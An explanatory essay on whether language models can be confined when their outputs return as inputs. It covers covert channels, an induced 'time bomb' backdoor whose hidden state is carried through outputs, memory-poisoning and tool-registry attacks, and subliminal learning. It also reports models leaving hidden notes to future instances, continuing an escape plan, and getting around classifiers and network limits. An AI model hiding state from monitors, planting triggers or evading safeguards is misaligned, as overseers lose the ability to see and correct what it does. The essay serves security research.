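# Can AI systems be confined when their outputs can become their future inputs?

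## What is confinement, and why must a confined program have no memory?

In computer security, confinement means running a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except those its user allows. The problem arises whenever people give private data to software they did not write and cannot inspect. Lampson (1973) named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* and proposed a first set of rules for confining a program. The first is that a confined program must keep no memory from one run to the next.

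Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, now handle a great deal of private data. A model starts every run from the same fixed parameters and discards its working state at the end, so it seems to satisfy by design the rule that a confined program must have no memory. But the text it wrote remains after the run, and people save it, forward it, edit it, and quite often give it to a model again. How much of the older security theory applies to such a program depends on whether it still counts as memoryless.

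### The customer, the service and the owner

Lampson's case has three parties: a customer who wants a computation done on some data, a service, which is the program that does it, and the service's owner, who supplies the program. The owner may want to keep the program's workings private, so the customer cannot simply read the code. For example, a customer using an outside vendor's tax program has to give it income figures but does not want the vendor to see them.

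By 1973 designers knew how to stop a service from reading files it had no right to read. The service could still harm a customer by computing the wrong answer or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves no evidence that the customer can use to claim compensation. Access control doesn't prevent leaks, because the customer has given the service permission to read the data and the harm comes from where the data goes afterwards.

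Lampson treated confinement as a constraint that someone imposes on a program's run, and he wanted to be able to impose it on any program, including a hostile one. He promised only that a confined program could not leak information, not that every program would keep working. A program that tries to escape may get stuck.

### Seven ways out

Lampson listed possible leaks, numbered from 0 to 6. Leak 0 is a service with memory, which collects data during the customer's run and gives it to its owner when the owner next calls it. In the tax example, the program stores the income figures in a variable that outlives the run. A week later the vendor starts the same program, types an agreed input, and the program prints the figures. None of this looks like a breach, because the service wrote to no file, contacted nobody, and only answered the person who called it, as any service does.

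Leaks 1 to 3 use ordinary operating system features. The service can write to a permanent file in its owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner reads before the run ends, or send a message to a process that the owner controls.

Leak 4 is the bill. The owner must receive a copy, so the customer cannot block it, and the service can hide data in the amount. If the charge is about ten dollars and nobody checks the cents, the service can choose among a hundred possible endings. That choice conveys log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is enough to place the customer's income in one of a hundred bands. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that getting to zero would take much more. If the owner pays for the machine time, the service can also encode data in how much time it uses, but making the customer pay removes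 that option. Unlike a secret file, the bill is something everyone wants sent, so the hidden data travels inside content that the rules permit.

The last two leaks are subtler, and Lampson credits both to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Leak 5 uses file locks. Some systems prevent a program from opening a file for writing while another program is reading it. A service with only read permission can therefore send one bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and the owner's program can detect which by trying to open the file for writing. With three such files, one for the bit and two for signalling "sent" and "received", the two programs can pass a stream of bits. In leak 6, the service varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and a program running at the same time detects the effect on the machine's performance. This channel is noisy, but codes from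 information theory can get the message through reliably however small the effect is, provided it is not zero, although the rate may be very low.

### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels use anything the supervisor (the core of the operating system) maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, either soon afterwards or much later. They include files, messages and file locks. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. He used "covert" only for channels that nobody intended for information transfer, such as the service's effect on system load.

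The terms later changed meaning. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the US Defense Department's security criteria of the 1980s, defines a covert channel as any channel that a process can exploit to transfer information against the system's security policy. It recognises two types. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of system resources so that another sees a change in response time. This definition counts storage channels as covert, though Lampson had kept the two separate, and what he called covert channels are now mostly classed as timing channels. The newer scheme omits his legitimate channels. Millen explains in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the field now calls this kind of leak information hiding, in which two parties who are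 allowed to communicate hide forbidden content inside permitted content.

Storage channels and timing channels are not sharply distinct. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) kept the two terms only for consistency with the official criteria and saw no fundamental difference in theory. If a sender and receiver stop using a stored "bit ready" signal and watch a clock instead, their storage channel becomes a timing channel. I think the distinction still has some practical use, but access rules tend to miss both types.

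As a young researcher, Millen had just proved that an operating system kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard formal statement of who may read and write what. The kernel's designer then explained to him that a process at a high security level could signal to one at a low level by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but the model did not cover disk quotas.

### The rules, in order

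Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it must not be able to "preserve information within itself from one call to ...". He thought this was easy to enforce. In ALGOL, a programming language of the period, a procedure is memoryless if it refers to no global variables and has no "own" variables, which keep their values between calls. He spends one short paragraph on this and moves on with the words "Taking this for granted".

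The next rule is total isolation, which means a confined program calls no other program. This is enough to ensure confinement, but it is quite impractical, because even asking the operating system to open a file is a call. The trick with file locks shows that such a harmless-looking request can leak information. Paging and time-slicing, which the system performs without any request from the program, also cause trouble.

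Transitivity relaxes the ban by letting a confined program call other programs, provided each is either trusted or also confined. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. The difficulty then falls to its designers, who must find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone had a rigorous way to do this in a system of even moderate complexity, and for the sake of argument he treated his own examples as the full list of channels.

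Lampson proposed masking for legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller determines everything the program puts into them. The customer therefore determines the bill. Lampson admitted that this looks absurd but pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the sum, and the vendor may refuse the job. For covert channels, he added a rule called enforcement, which requires the supervisor to hold the program to what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic.

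Enforcement can take a lot of resources. For a customer who will accept some leakage, Lampson suggests a less demanding alternative, which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels, meaning the highest rate at which they can carry information reliably. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) finds that a customer who cannot compute the bill, and can only check that it looks plausible, is left with only an upper limit on the leak. That limit is the estimated capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages.

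### Why the other rules need the first

A little notation shows how much rests on memorylessness. Write the service as a function f. Without memory, it turns an input x into an output

y = f(x).

The customer calls a memoryless program f with private data x₁ and receives f(x₁). The owner later calls it with x₂ and receives f(x₂), which does not depend on x₁. The owner therefore learns nothing about the customer from the second call, no matter how hostile the author of f is.

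Now give the service a memory s, which each call reads and updates:

(y, s′) = f(x, s).

The customer's call leaves behind a memory s₁ that depends on x₁. The owner's call computes its answer from both x₂ and s₁, so the answer can directly reveal the private data.

None of the later rules prevents this leak. Total isolation stops the service from calling other programs, but here the owner called the service. Transitivity applies only to programs that the service calls, and it calls none. Masking lets the caller control the channels, and the caller in the second run is the owner, so enforcement holds the program to the owner's wishes. A limit on covert channels does not restrict the answer that a service returns to its caller. The data escapes even though both runs obey every rule, because each rule protects only one call at a time. Lampson's count fits this reading, since his list has seven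 entries but he speaks of six examples when he sorts them into channels, leaving out the service with memory.

### What a language model keeps and what it discards

A language model takes text split into short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes three places where a product built on a language model can hold information. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, hold a lossy compression of the training data and do not change in use. The context holds the current input, including the conversation so far and any fetched documents. Outside the model, the product may keep logs, user profiles and databases, and insert parts of them into later prompts.

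While it runs, the model also produces a mass of intermediate results. *MemOS* (2025), a design for managing memory in AI systems, names the main ones: hidden states, and the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens so that the model need not compute them again. They influence each token that follows. According to the survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), systems typically discard such working state once the run ends. (Both works call it "implicit memory", a term that has a different meaning in the research on returning outputs.)

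A session is one self-contained run from first input to last output. It begins with the weights and an input, and the context and cache grow as it proceeds. Afterwards, the weights are unchanged, the cache is gone, and someone else has the output. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the model as f(p) → a, from prompt to answer, and describes language models as "memory-less functions", which is almost word for word Lampson's first condition. State is information from earlier that can change what the model does later. Users who want to carry state from one call to the next must put it in the new prompt.

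A chatbot's apparent memory is a transcript that the application keeps and resends. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request. The earlier replies in that conversation need not come from Claude, since developers can write them themselves. Developers can also choose a trial feature that stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, where it expires five minutes after the last request and is deleted within an hour of its last use. The service can therefore store a conversation even though the model itself is stateless.

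Lin warns against reading too much into the word "stateless", which he uses to mean only that the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The product around the model may still store a lot of information, and its operator may use the logs to train a later model. It is therefore a mistake to assume that a chatbot retains either nothing or everything.

### Memoryless inside, remembered outside

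A language model passes the ALGOL test because its weights are constants and it has no variable that keeps a value between calls. But Lampson's condition covers only information that a program preserves "within itself", and a model's output can be preserved outside it. In *Position*, Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) describe a programmer who has an assistant write some code and later pastes that code into a fresh session to adapt it. Emails, support tickets and translated articles come back to models in similar ways. Reingestion is the return of a model's earlier output as input to the same or another model.

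The second input x₂ now contains the first output, f(x₁), so the second answer can depend on x₁ even though f itself kept nothing. The file or inbox serves as the memory s. Salem and colleagues use "implicit memory" for a model's ability to encode state in its outputs and recover it when those outputs return as inputs.

Lampson had no reason to worry about outputs becoming inputs, because in his case the answer goes to the customer, who has every right to it, and goes no further. An answer that comes back as input is both a legitimate channel, because the model was supposed to write the text, and a storage channel, because a later run reads what an earlier run wrote. Lampson's remedy for legitimate channels fits this case badly, because although a customer can work out a bill from a price list, she cannot work out in advance the answer she is asking the model to provide. Schroeder de Witt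 adds that learned agents generally have no complete specification of their behaviour that anyone could certify them against.

### Secrecy and influence

For systems like these, "confinement" covers both keeping secrets from outsiders, which was Lampson's concern, and keeping one session from influencing another, whoever the users are.

Security engineers have long called these two concerns secrecy and integrity. Gligor stresses that covert channels matter equally to both, and illustrates integrity with a program that prints a company's cheques. Code hidden in the program receives covert input from a less trusted user, who can then make it issue cheques for dubious reasons. The covert input does harm even though no secret leaves the company. *Hidden in Memory*, a study of AI assistants with built-in memory, examines the same type of attack. An adversary plants text in a document, webpage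 or code repository, and the text causes the assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory can lie dormant before resurfacing in several later conversations.

Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other. A company that keeps all its model's outputs in-house may not have to worry about outside readers, but Monday's session can still influence Thursday's. A model whose outputs never return to it can still put a customer's secret into an email to a stranger. Lampson required memorylessness as a means to secrecy. Under the second aim, memorylessness is itself the goal, and an output that returns to the model can defeat it even if everyone who handled the text had permission to read it.

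## How can a language model carry state through its own outputs?

An output can carry state only if a model later reads it. How much this matters therefore depends first on how often models read model-written text, and by what route. People enter some of it by hand, software fetches some automatically, and some returns much later as training data.

### The routes back

Code is the most familiar way for a model's output to return as input. When a programmer pastes a function the model wrote into a new session, the model receives it word for word, including the comments and variable names. Email can also return a model's output, without anyone deciding to do so. An assistant drafts a reply to a customer, the customer's answer quotes the draft, and the assistant reads the whole thread before it writes again. Support tickets build up a similar history.

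A retrieval database carries a model's outputs into later prompts without any user passing them along. It indexes a company's reports, manuals and closed tickets, and for each new question the software finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. Once a model has written some of those documents, its text reaches sessions whose users have never seen it. The same passage can return hundreds of times, alongside passages written at very different times.

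AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, often keep notes files because a long task does not fit into one session. The agent records its progress in one session and reads the notes at the start of the next. When several agents share a job, one agent's output becomes another's input within seconds, and the two agents may be different models.

The slowest route is through training. People publish model-written text on the web, and developers collect web text to train new models. Developers also deliberately train models on other models' outputs, because this is an inexpensive way to pass on skills. In both cases, the text influences the new model's weights, not just one session's context.

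Code and quoted email return to the model nearly verbatim, while a summary or translation keeps the content but changes the words. This difference affects which kinds of hidden state can return with the text.

There are good figures for how much text models write, but not for how often models later read it. *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found AI content in 74% of 900,000 new web pages, and press reports that AI wrote over 25% of Google's code in 2024 and up to 30% of Microsoft's in 2025. Those shares are probably higher now. Even at the old levels, models that read from shared stores must routinely take in model-written text. If a model wrote a quarter of the passages in a database, and a session loads twenty of them at random, the chance that none is model-written is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

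### Implicit and explicit memory

Explicit memory is a store, such as a notes file, user profile or database, that the surrounding system provides for keeping information between sessions. The system's operator knows it exists and can inspect, restrict or empty it.

With implicit memory, the state travels in the model's ordinary outputs rather than in a separate store. The model must be able to write the state and read it back, and someone or something must return the text to it. The model doesn't need information about who will return the text or when.

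The visible content of a returning document also influences the next session. A report that mentions a lawsuit will lead the model to discuss the lawsuit. Anyone who reads the report can predict this, whereas implicit memory adds information that the reader does not notice. The two kinds of memory can overlap, since a model could hide extra state in an explicit notes file. An operator who read the file and found nothing wrong would then have missed the hidden state.

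### Why the state can only grow

The simplest implicit memory is a counter. The model adds one hidden mark to each output and copies any marks it finds in the input. Salem and colleagues also built a conditional version, which adds a mark only when the input mentions profit. An output with three marks shows that at least three earlier sessions met the condition. The true number may be higher, because the user may have returned an old copy and left out a newer one.

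Old copies are the main difficulty for any memory of this kind. In a computer's ordinary memory, writing a new value destroys the old one. A model's outputs are scattered across files, inboxes and databases, and the model cannot change them later, so a session may receive the latest version, an early one, or several at once.

Suppose that state consists of a row of bits, each 0 until some condition occurs and 1 afterwards. A model that finds a 0 cannot tell whether an earlier session deleted a 1 or whether the text simply predates the condition. If it treated every 0 as a deletion, each stale copy would erase real information. The safe rule is to keep every 1 that appears anywhere, which makes the memory append-only. Combining copies by this rule is a bitwise OR, written ∨, in which a bit of the result is 1 if that bit is 1 in any of the copies. For a session that receives texts carrying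 states s₁ to sₖ, together with new material x, the new state is

s′ = s₁ ∨ s₂ ∨ … ∨ sₖ ∨ d(x),

where d(x) has a 1 for each condition that the new material meets.

For example, take three bits and a rule that the model changes its behaviour once all three are 1.

- In session 1 nothing returns, and the user's material meets the first condition. The state is 000 ∨ 100 = 100, and the user saves the output as document A.
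- In session 2 the user supplies document A and new material that meets the third condition. The state is 100 ∨ 001 = 101, which goes into document B.
- In session 3 a retrieval system supplies both documents, and the new material meets the second condition. The state is 100 ∨ 101 ∨ 010 = 111, and the behaviour changes.

The material the user brought to session 3 met only one condition. To explain the odd behaviour, an investigator would have to find documents A and B and know how to read them.

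If session 2 clears the first bit, document B carries 001. Session 3 then receives 100 from document A and 001 from document B, and the OR restores the first bit. The deletion would have worked only if no later session received document A. A scheme could reserve another bit to mean "condition 1 no longer holds", but setting that bit is another addition, and it works only once.

The OR rule suits untidy storage because copies can arrive in any order and reading the same copy twice changes nothing. But OR never clears a bit, so eight bits can change at most eight times. Such a memory can gather evidence towards a trigger, but it is poorly suited to notes that need repeated revision. It can also lose count when histories branch. If two people each continue from an output with one mark, both new outputs carry the same two marks, and combining them by OR still gives two, although three sessions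 have taken place.

### A trigger spread over eight conditions

Salem and colleagues used this mechanism to build what they call a time bomb, a hidden behaviour that activates only after a series of sessions has met all its conditions. They chose eight signs that a business is in financial trouble:

- a net loss
- a cash-flow deficit
- suppliers refusing to deliver
- a cut in its credit line
- a breach of loan terms
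- a tax lien
- a court judgment against it
- missed wages

Each sign controls one bit. The signs are ideas rather than fixed keywords, so the model has to understand the text to recognize them. Once all eight bits are 1, the model urges the user to buy a fictional cryptocurrency. A tester who tries single prompts may see nothing wrong, because the trigger depends on the history.

They tried two ways of planting the behaviour. In the first, an attacker controls only the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which users usually do not see. In the second, the attacker fine-tunes an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and releases the altered version. This is close to Lampson's original case, since the customer runs a program whose author has planted something in it.

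GPT-4o wrote and labelled 6,000 queries, each mentioning none, some or all of the signs. Salem and colleagues paired each query with five random eight-bit states, which gave 30,000 inputs that appeared to have a history. The prompted test used 999 cases, split equally among three tasks: setting the right bits when nothing had been carried over, combining carried bits with new ones, and activating when all eight bits were 1. Salem and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models on the same measures, using a quarter of the data that they had held out from training.

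| Model | Sets all 8 bits correctly (%) | Carries and updates all 8 correctly (%) | Correct activation (%) | False activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompted, without reasoning** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 30.3 | 98.2 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 26.4 | 31.2 | 75.4 | 13.2 |
| **Prompted, with reasoning** | | | | |
| o3-mini | 60.4 | 52.3 | 79.0 | 0.5 |
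| o4-mini | 64.3 | 67.3 | 92.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 65.5 | 78.7 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 65.8 | 81.1 | 99.1 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.2 | 74.5 | 99.7 | 2.3 |
| **Fine-tuned** | | | | |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 78.7 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78.6 | 89.5 | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80.5 | 89.2 | 96.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.4 | 90.2 | 94.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 1.3 |
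| Gemma 3 4B | 77.8 | 88.6 | 96.1 | 1.6 |

Models that reason before answering did far better than those that don't. The clearest example is GPT-5.2, where turning on reasoning raised the share of correctly carried states from 31.2% to about 80% and nearly eliminated false activation. Salem and colleagues suspect that the model checks for each sign before it writes, but they couldn't confirm this because they couldn't see its reasoning.

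Fine-tuning did better again, even in a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It also had little effect on how well the models predicted ordinary text. On 10,000 unrelated examples, their average loss and perplexity stayed within 1% of those of clean counterparts. Part of fine-tuning's advantage may come from the labels, though. GPT-4o decided which signs each query contained, and the fine-tuned models could learn from thousands of its decisions, whereas a prompted model was marked wrong if it read a borderline query differently.

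In the first two columns, one wrong bit out of eight counts as a failure. GPT-5.2 (high) set 94.9% of individual bits correctly. If errors are independent across bits, it would set all eight correctly with probability 0.949⁸, or about 66%, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

Most models carried a state more accurately than they set one, probably in large part because of the OR rule. If a carried bit is already 1, the result is 1 however the model interprets the new text, so about half of its misinterpretations have no effect when the carried states are random. The smallest Qwen model got 3.4% of bits wrong when setting them. Half of that is 1.7%, close to its actual error of 2.0% when carrying. This rough estimate suggests that it copied old bits almost perfectly and that nearly all its mistakes came from misinterpreting the new text.

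GPT-4o activated in 98.2% of the cases where it should have, but also in 29.4% of the cases where it should not have, which makes the first figure less impressive. The activation test also gave the model a complete row of 1s, so it shows that models recognise a full state, not that they can build one up.

The same caution applies to every figure in the table, because each measures a single step. Salem and colleagues simulated the carried state by attaching random bits to fresh queries, rather than feeding one session's output into the next until the trigger went off. A real chain would have to succeed at several steps in a row, and any errors would build up. The text would also have to return each time with its hidden marks intact, and the marks Salem and colleagues used were invisible characters that simple cleaning removes.

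The experiments show that current methods can induce each step, in small open models as well as large commercial ones. They do not measure how likely a planted time bomb is to go off in use. The strongest model in the experiments, GPT-5.2, is no longer current. The gain from reasoning suggests that newer models would score higher, but this has not been measured.

### Does it happen without an attacker?

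In these experiments, researchers told or trained the model to carry state. Salem and colleagues call this "induced" implicit memory, and call it "organic" when a model starts doing it spontaneously. They do not claim that any current model has organic implicit memory, but they take the possibility seriously because carrying state could be useful for ordinary work. A model that repeatedly revises the same document, with no memory provided, might do better if each version held a compact record of earlier decisions. Training that rewards better revisions could then reinforce this behavior without anyone asking for it.

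They also describe a more speculative path, in which attackers' hidden encodings become common in published text and later models learn the technique from their training data.

The nearest evidence from a developer is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report of the model's test results at release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of the model and found instances of it "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" to try to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

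In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and the snapshot had a serious fault that made it obey harmful instructions too readily. Anthropic had no results from these tests for the finished model, but judged from similar scenarios that it behaved roughly like other deployed models. The finding is therefore evidence that a model under strong pressure will try to pass information to later sessions, but not evidence of implicit memory, which would require a model to put the information into ordinary work and recover it afterwards.

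In another result from the same system card, testers gave Claude Opus 4 a scenario in which it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, along with a progress file supposedly left by an earlier instance. The model read the file and continued the plan without questioning it. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to the user, in this case a past instance of the model, and found the behaviour largely still present in the final model. A note evidently does not have to be hidden to change a later session's behaviour a great deal.

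In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use of Claude Opus 5 had caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. This is mildly reassuring about motive but is weaker evidence about hidden state, which a monitor reading one session at a time could easily miss. Spontaneous implicit memory remains a hypothesis, because there is a plausible incentive for it but no demonstrated case.

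### When the system provides the memory

An attacker may not need hidden marks to influence later sessions if the assistant already has a memory. To be influenced by a planted false memory, the assistant must store it, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. *Hidden in Memory* measured how often the attack succeeds at each stage.

Getting the false memory stored was the easy part of the attack for most models. When the assistant managed its own memory and the false memory concerned its conversational behaviour, the attack succeeded in 99.8% of cases on GPT-5.5, 95.0% on Kimi K2.6 and 64.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. False memories meant to change how an agent acts, for instance where it sends files, were harder to plant, with success rates of 91.5%, 81.0% and 6.5% in the same order. Rates were generally lower when a separate program managed the memory. In a small check on the live web products,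 the attack also planted its memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT and Claude.

The memory was retrieved in 90 to 98% of later sessions on a related subject but in only 3 to 18% of unrelated ones. Once an agent had retrieved it for a related task, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of cases. Counting failures at all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9% of related conversations and 3.0 to 66.0% of related agent tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated sessions.

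Instructions telling the assistant not to form memories from outside documents helped some models more than others. The best instruction cut the storing rate to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Kimi K2.6 it cut the rate to 6.2%, but an attacker who adapted to the defence got it back up to 64.6%.

State can also collect in parts of an agent system that few people think of as memory. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) examines the registries that link a tool's name to the code that runs when an agent calls it. If one agent registers a date-formatting tool with its own preferences, another agent that later calls the tool by name gets those preferences too, and the log shows only a successful call. In a panel of twenty models, this contamination affected between 20% and 100% of test responses, but it fell to zero without the link from name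 to code.

Whether content persisted depended on its type. On Llama 3.1 8B, planted preferences and instructions still had their full effect after ten turns, while the effect of an imposed persona fell from 90% to 10%. Llama corrected false facts, but two Qwen models did not. When Wang passed work along a chain of four agents, contamination grew from 40% to 75%.

These results are weaker than the memory-poisoning ones. They cover ten turns of conversation rather than ten sessions, and the Llama figures rest on ten trials per type. One of Wang's injection methods puts the planted text into the system prompt, which a model normally receives again at every turn, so the effect would be expected to last. In 6,000 runs of ordinary tool-using tasks, the mechanism changed behaviour by about 5% but barely changed the success rate. Wang has also withdrawn several significance tests and revised the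 headline numbers. The conference abstract of *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reported threefold growth along the chain, but the corrected version reports 1.9-fold growth.

### State that returns through training

A model's output can change another model's weights only through training. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often acquired the trait.

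In this experiment, the teacher's trait slightly shifts its choice of numbers, and training on those numbers shifts the student in a similar direction. Nobody designs a code, whereas the time bomb needs a scheme that tells the model what each hidden bit means. Researchers still plant the trait deliberately, so this isn't organic implicit memory either. But the experiment shows that outputs can carry state that no one knows how to read, including the person who planted the trait.

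The effect is real but varies by model and by preference. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found it strongly in Qwen 2.5, more weakly in Gemma 3 and hardly at all in Ministral. In the most striking case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. But Qwen's preference for elephants, dogs and tigers went down. A simple classifier could barely distinguish one teacher's number lists from neutral ones.

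Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, transfer peaked when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on context. One student model named the wolf in 97.9% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, and in under 1% when given a different one.

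In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small research model, so LoRA cannot be necessary in general. The dependence on context is harder to dismiss, and it would matter in practice because a model may carry a trait that appears only under one system prompt.

Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must be the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen for three animal traits. Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models, even ones with different architectures, but it was much smaller. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed the trait more strongly than every control, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between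 Pythia and OLMo, 14% of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The two findings are reasonably consistent, since an effect that small would be easy to miss in a test of three traits. A developer who fine-tunes a model on its own outputs is therefore much more exposed to this transfer than one who trains a new model from scratch on text from an older one.

Traits can also pass through ordinary writing, which is less artificial than number lists. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased existing text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases were faithful. The student's preference for the teacher's favourite animal still rose by about 11 to 19 percentage points, and it rose about as much when the text contradicted that preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight further tasks. Results for summarising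 were mixed, as a liking for whales passed on almost completely but a liking for giraffes did not pass on at all.

The trait can also affect images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number sequences and then used them as the text-reading part of an image generator. The generator drew the preferred animal more often than it did with the original model, but preferences for a colour or a style did not carry over to the pictures.

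## How much information can a returning output carry?

The time bomb that Salem and colleagues built has a hidden state of only eight bits. An ordinary reply can carry much more, though errors can destroy the state as it passes from session to session. Claude Shannon's information theory gives a way to estimate how much a reply can carry and how much is lost to errors.

### From surprise to capacity

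The theory starts from surprise. An event with probability P has a surprise of −log₂ P bits, so a certain event has none, heads on a fair coin has one bit, and a one-in-eight chance has three. The entropy of a random variable X is its average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits, because an observer can usually guess the result.

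Now let X be what a sender puts into a channel and Y what the receiver gets out. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after the receiver has seen Y. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty that seeing Y removed:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

On a perfect channel nothing remains uncertain, so the mutual information equals H(X). If Y is unrelated to X, it is zero. The sender can't do anything about the noise but can choose how often to use each symbol, and some choices get more information across than others. The capacity per use is the result of the best choice:

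C = max I(X;Y).

A sender with a good enough code can transmit at any rate below capacity with errors as rare as desired. No code can do this above capacity.

Millen, in *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), applied these definitions to a very small computer that stores a single bit. Any user can flip the bit and any user can read it. One user tries to signal to another by flipping it or leaving it alone, while other people flip it for reasons of their own. If q is the probability that the others make an even number of flips between two readings, the capacity is

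C = 1 − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. When nobody else is active, q is 1 and each reading conveys a full bit. At q = 0.9 the capacity is 0.53 bits, and at q = 0.5 it is zero, even though every flip by the sender still changes the stored bit. The capacity of this machine therefore depends on the habits of its other users as well as on its design.

To get a rate per unit of time, divide by the average time E(T) that a symbol takes to send:

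C = max I(X;Y)/E(T).

The two measures can differ greatly. Millen notes that a receiver who looks very rarely may learn a lot from each reading but still receive almost nothing per second.

### The price of noise

The last formula shows two ways to reduce a leak. Adding noise raises H(X|Y), which shrinks the top of the fraction, and adding delay increases the bottom. Both usually slow down legitimate users too. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, worked out the slowdown from noise for a database that keeps copies of its less secret records at higher security levels.

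When a low-level user, Low, updates a record, every higher-level user who holds a copy votes to commit or abort, and a single abort cancels the update. A trusted component counts the votes and tells Low only the result. A hostile program at a higher level, High, can still signal to Low through its vote. To send a 1, High aborts, and Low always sees the update fail. To send a 0, High commits, but Low sees the update succeed only if everyone else commits too. If each of n other users independently aborts with probability p, a 0 arrives correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and otherwise looks like a 1. Engineers call a channel with one reliable symbol and one unreliable symbol a Z-channel, because its diagram looks like the letter Z.

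The system could add noise by making aborts more common. But honest updates would then fail more often too, and with no hostile program present Low would need 1/(1 − p)ⁿ⁺² attempts on average. Moskowitz and Kang plotted the case of thirteen other users, for which the formulas give these values:

| Chance that each user aborts | Capacity (bits per attempt) | Average attempts per successful update |
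|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

At an abort rate of 20%, the leak is about 34 times smaller, but an update takes about 28 times as many attempts, so the noise hardly changes the leak per completed update.

The trade is not always this bad. Moskowitz and Kang also describe a device called the pump, which holds messages from a low system to a high one and acknowledges them after random delays. The delays are based on the high system's recent average response time, so if the two systems work at similar speeds, an honest sender waits about as long as it would without the pump.

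For a model's outputs, noise means changing the text before it returns, and delay means holding it back. Delay is a weak defence here because a document stored for a month still contains all its information. Delay lowers the bits per second but not the bits per return.

### Where the official limits came from

Security engineers call the Defense Department's criteria of the 1980s the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. In them, *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three levels for the rate of a leak:

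- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's rate is high, and a system with such a channel should not count as secure.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 1 bit in 10 seconds, administrators should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

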